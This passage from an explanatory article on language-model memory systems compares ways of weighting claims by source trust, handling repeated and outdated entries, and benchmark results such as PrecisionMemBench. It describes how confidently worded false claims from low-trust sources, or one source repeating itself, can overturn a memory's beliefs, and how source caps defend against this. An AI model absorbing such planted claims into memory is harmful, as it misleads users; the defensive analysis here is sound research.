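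Singh then had a model estimate reliability from the wording, so that "maybe" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. On invented cases with conflicting or outdated statements, Nous gave the right current value every time, compared with 67 per cent for keeping the newest value and 90 per cent for a model that read all the statements. But Singh had written these cases so that confident statements were usually true. In another set, where the false statements were the confident ones, Nous got every case wrong.

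Anyone can write confidently. A false claim that began with "Confirmed" received an average reliability of 0.96, enough to multiply its odds by 24. Singh therefore gives each source a trust value and uses the lower of the two numbers:

reliability = the lower of (trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

If web pages have a trust value of 0.2, the confident false claim gets 0.2 instead of 0.96. In a simulation, 50 such claims failed to overturn a belief supported by four trusted claims. When Nous relied on wording alone, 50 such claims overturned the belief every time.

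At a trust value of 0.2, each claim multiplies the odds that it is true by a quarter, so the 50 claims strengthened the belief they contradicted. A true correction from the web would also lower its own odds. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with a trust value of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent. Karunanidhi's test of ranking by source, described earlier, found a similar loss when the right answers came from outside.

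The protection stops working when trust in the source rises above about 0.55. For a fact with *n* possible values instead of two, the formula's break-even point is 1/*n*, so a fact with many possible values would need a stricter limit. False claims also get through if a trusted tool repeats them. In Singh's test, these repeated claims succeeded every time unless the system gave them the trust value of their original source. Singh set all the trust values by hand and has not built a system that can trace claims back to their original source.

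### One source, five claims

Singh's limit applies to each claim separately, so it does not limit how far one source can move a belief by repeating itself. Suppose a memory gives Kubrick a probability of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, and one film blog says five times that it was Hitchcock. If each claim halves the odds, which corresponds to a reliability of two thirds in Singh's formula, the five claims lower Kubrick's probability to about 22 per cent.

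| Claims counted | Odds for Kubrick | Probability of Kubrick (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 82 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 53 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 22 |

If the system treats the five claims as independent, the probability falls to 22 per cent, and the answer changes to Hitchcock after the fourth claim. If it counts the blog only once, the probability stays at 82 per cent. Only the second figure makes sense if the blog was repeating itself, because repetition adds no evidence.

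A cap on the whole source can undercount evidence. If a user corrects the assistant five times and checks a different reference book each time, the system would count those five pieces of evidence as one. The cap also would not stop the copied errors discussed earlier unless the system could tell that the pages had a common origin.

### A false source and a repeated mistake

ConsistencyGate tests whether an entry matches its source. If the film blog credits Hitchcock, the entry "Hitchcock directed *2001*" matches it and should pass all five checks. Zhang and Li warn that users may treat a filtered memory as verified when it agrees only with a text that may be wrong. BeliefMem would keep Kubrick as a possibility if another text had mentioned him, but it has no competing conclusion if the blog is its only source. Nous can discount the blog if somebody has given it a low trust value, but it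 would do nothing about an error in a good encyclopaedia.

The model's own mistakes are a different problem, because they can enter through a trusted source. Suppose the extraction step regularly makes the mistake in the earlier example and counts *2001* among a user's Hitchcock films. Nous would assign the entry high trust because it comes from the user's own conversation, and BeliefMem would raise its score when the mistake was repeated. ConsistencyGate has the best chance of catching the mistake because it checks the original words, but it usually relies on the same model to read them. A different model might help if it does not misread them in the same way.

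BeliefBank can catch this sort of error when its consequences conflict with related beliefs, as it did with the pine. This works when enough of those beliefs are right. If the model had also denied that a pine is a tree, the solver would have had no basis for selecting "plant" over "vertebrate". Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into a memory, a second, independent record greatly reduced the damage.

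### Entries that used to be true

An entry can also become false without anyone making a mistake. "User works at Google" may match its source exactly, come from the user and contradict nothing else in memory, yet be out of date because the user has changed jobs. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) explains that the link from a memory to its source stays correct after the source has been replaced. Checking the entry against the original conversation again would therefore not help, and the system has to look for a newer record.

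Nous has a partial remedy, which is to let an unconfirmed belief drift towards uncertainty. After time *t*, the probability of a value becomes

p(t) = λᵗ p(0) + (1 − λᵗ) ÷ n

where *n* is the number of possible values and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed. With λ at 0.99 per day and two possible values, a belief held at 90 per cent falls to about 70 per cent after 69 days. That might suit somebody's employer but not the director of *2001*, which will never change. Singh's LoCoMo tests never triggered this feature, so they give no evidence of whether it works.

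If the newer record is already in memory, the search should return it and leave out the old one. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called PrecisionMemBench. Each of its 89 cases specifies which entries a search must return or leave out from a memory of 35 entries. Some of the entries to leave out are decisions or preferences that have since changed. The cases also cover misspellings, similar names in different projects and changes of topic.

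Precision is the share of returned entries that the question required, and recall is the share of required entries that were returned. When asked what a login service depended on, Mem0 returned 18 entries, including one of the two that Flynt required. Its precision was 1/18, or 6 per cent, and its recall was 50 per cent. The table shows average precision and recall for seven of the 13 systems, and how many of the 43 cases that required a search each one passed.

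| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Cases passed out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 100 | 100 | 43 |
| Open Knowledge Format | 47 | 91 | 18 |
| Supermemory | 22 | 71 | 4 |
| Zep | 9 | 95 | 0 |
| Plain vector search | 9 | 100 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 6 | 99 | 0 |
| A-Mem | 6 | 99 | 0 |

Most of the systems found the right entry but returned many others with it. Larger models for comparing texts did not help, because an old decision and its replacement are about the same subject and use similar words. Tenure avoids this by marking entries as replaced and removing them before it ranks the rest. It keeps the old entries in a separate history, and a question that uses an outdated name still leads to the current entry.

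Flynt created both Tenure and the benchmark, so the perfect score mainly shows that Tenure does what its designer wanted. Low precision also doesn't necessarily mean wrong answers. A system that returns 18 entries when only one is relevant scores 6 per cent even if the right one comes first, and the model may well use that one. But outdated entries are a more serious distraction than irrelevant ones. In the MemSyco-Bench results described earlier, a model given both an old and a new preference was right half as often as when it was given only the new one.

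Flynt gives no separate score for outdated entries. The closest figure comes from another project, ctrl-memory, which counted the cases it passed as it improved its memory in stages. Filtering out replaced entries raised the total from 49 to 54. Because the benchmark's memory already contains the replacements, it mainly tests whether a search accounts for a change, not whether a system would have detected it.

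Other tests suggest that noticing that information has changed is only part of the difficulty. In an example from *SAGE* (2026), a memory recorded that a man's health had gone from "Excellent" to "Poor". The search left that entry out of its top ten results and returned an older, more favourable report, so the model answered "Highly Positive". In *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 such conflicts, models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the new information. They were also easily misled by questions based on the old information, much as they are by other false premises.

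Deleting old entries would keep them out of the search, but it relies on a model's judgement about what is old. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which each new statement prompts a model to keep, rewrite or delete the five most similar entries. With this method, only 1.3 per cent of answers were out of date. But searches returned no version of 13.3 per cent of the facts, because the model had deleted entries about people or things that the new statement did not concern. Tenure marks an entry as replaced and keeps it in the history, which would at least let somebody undo such a mistake.
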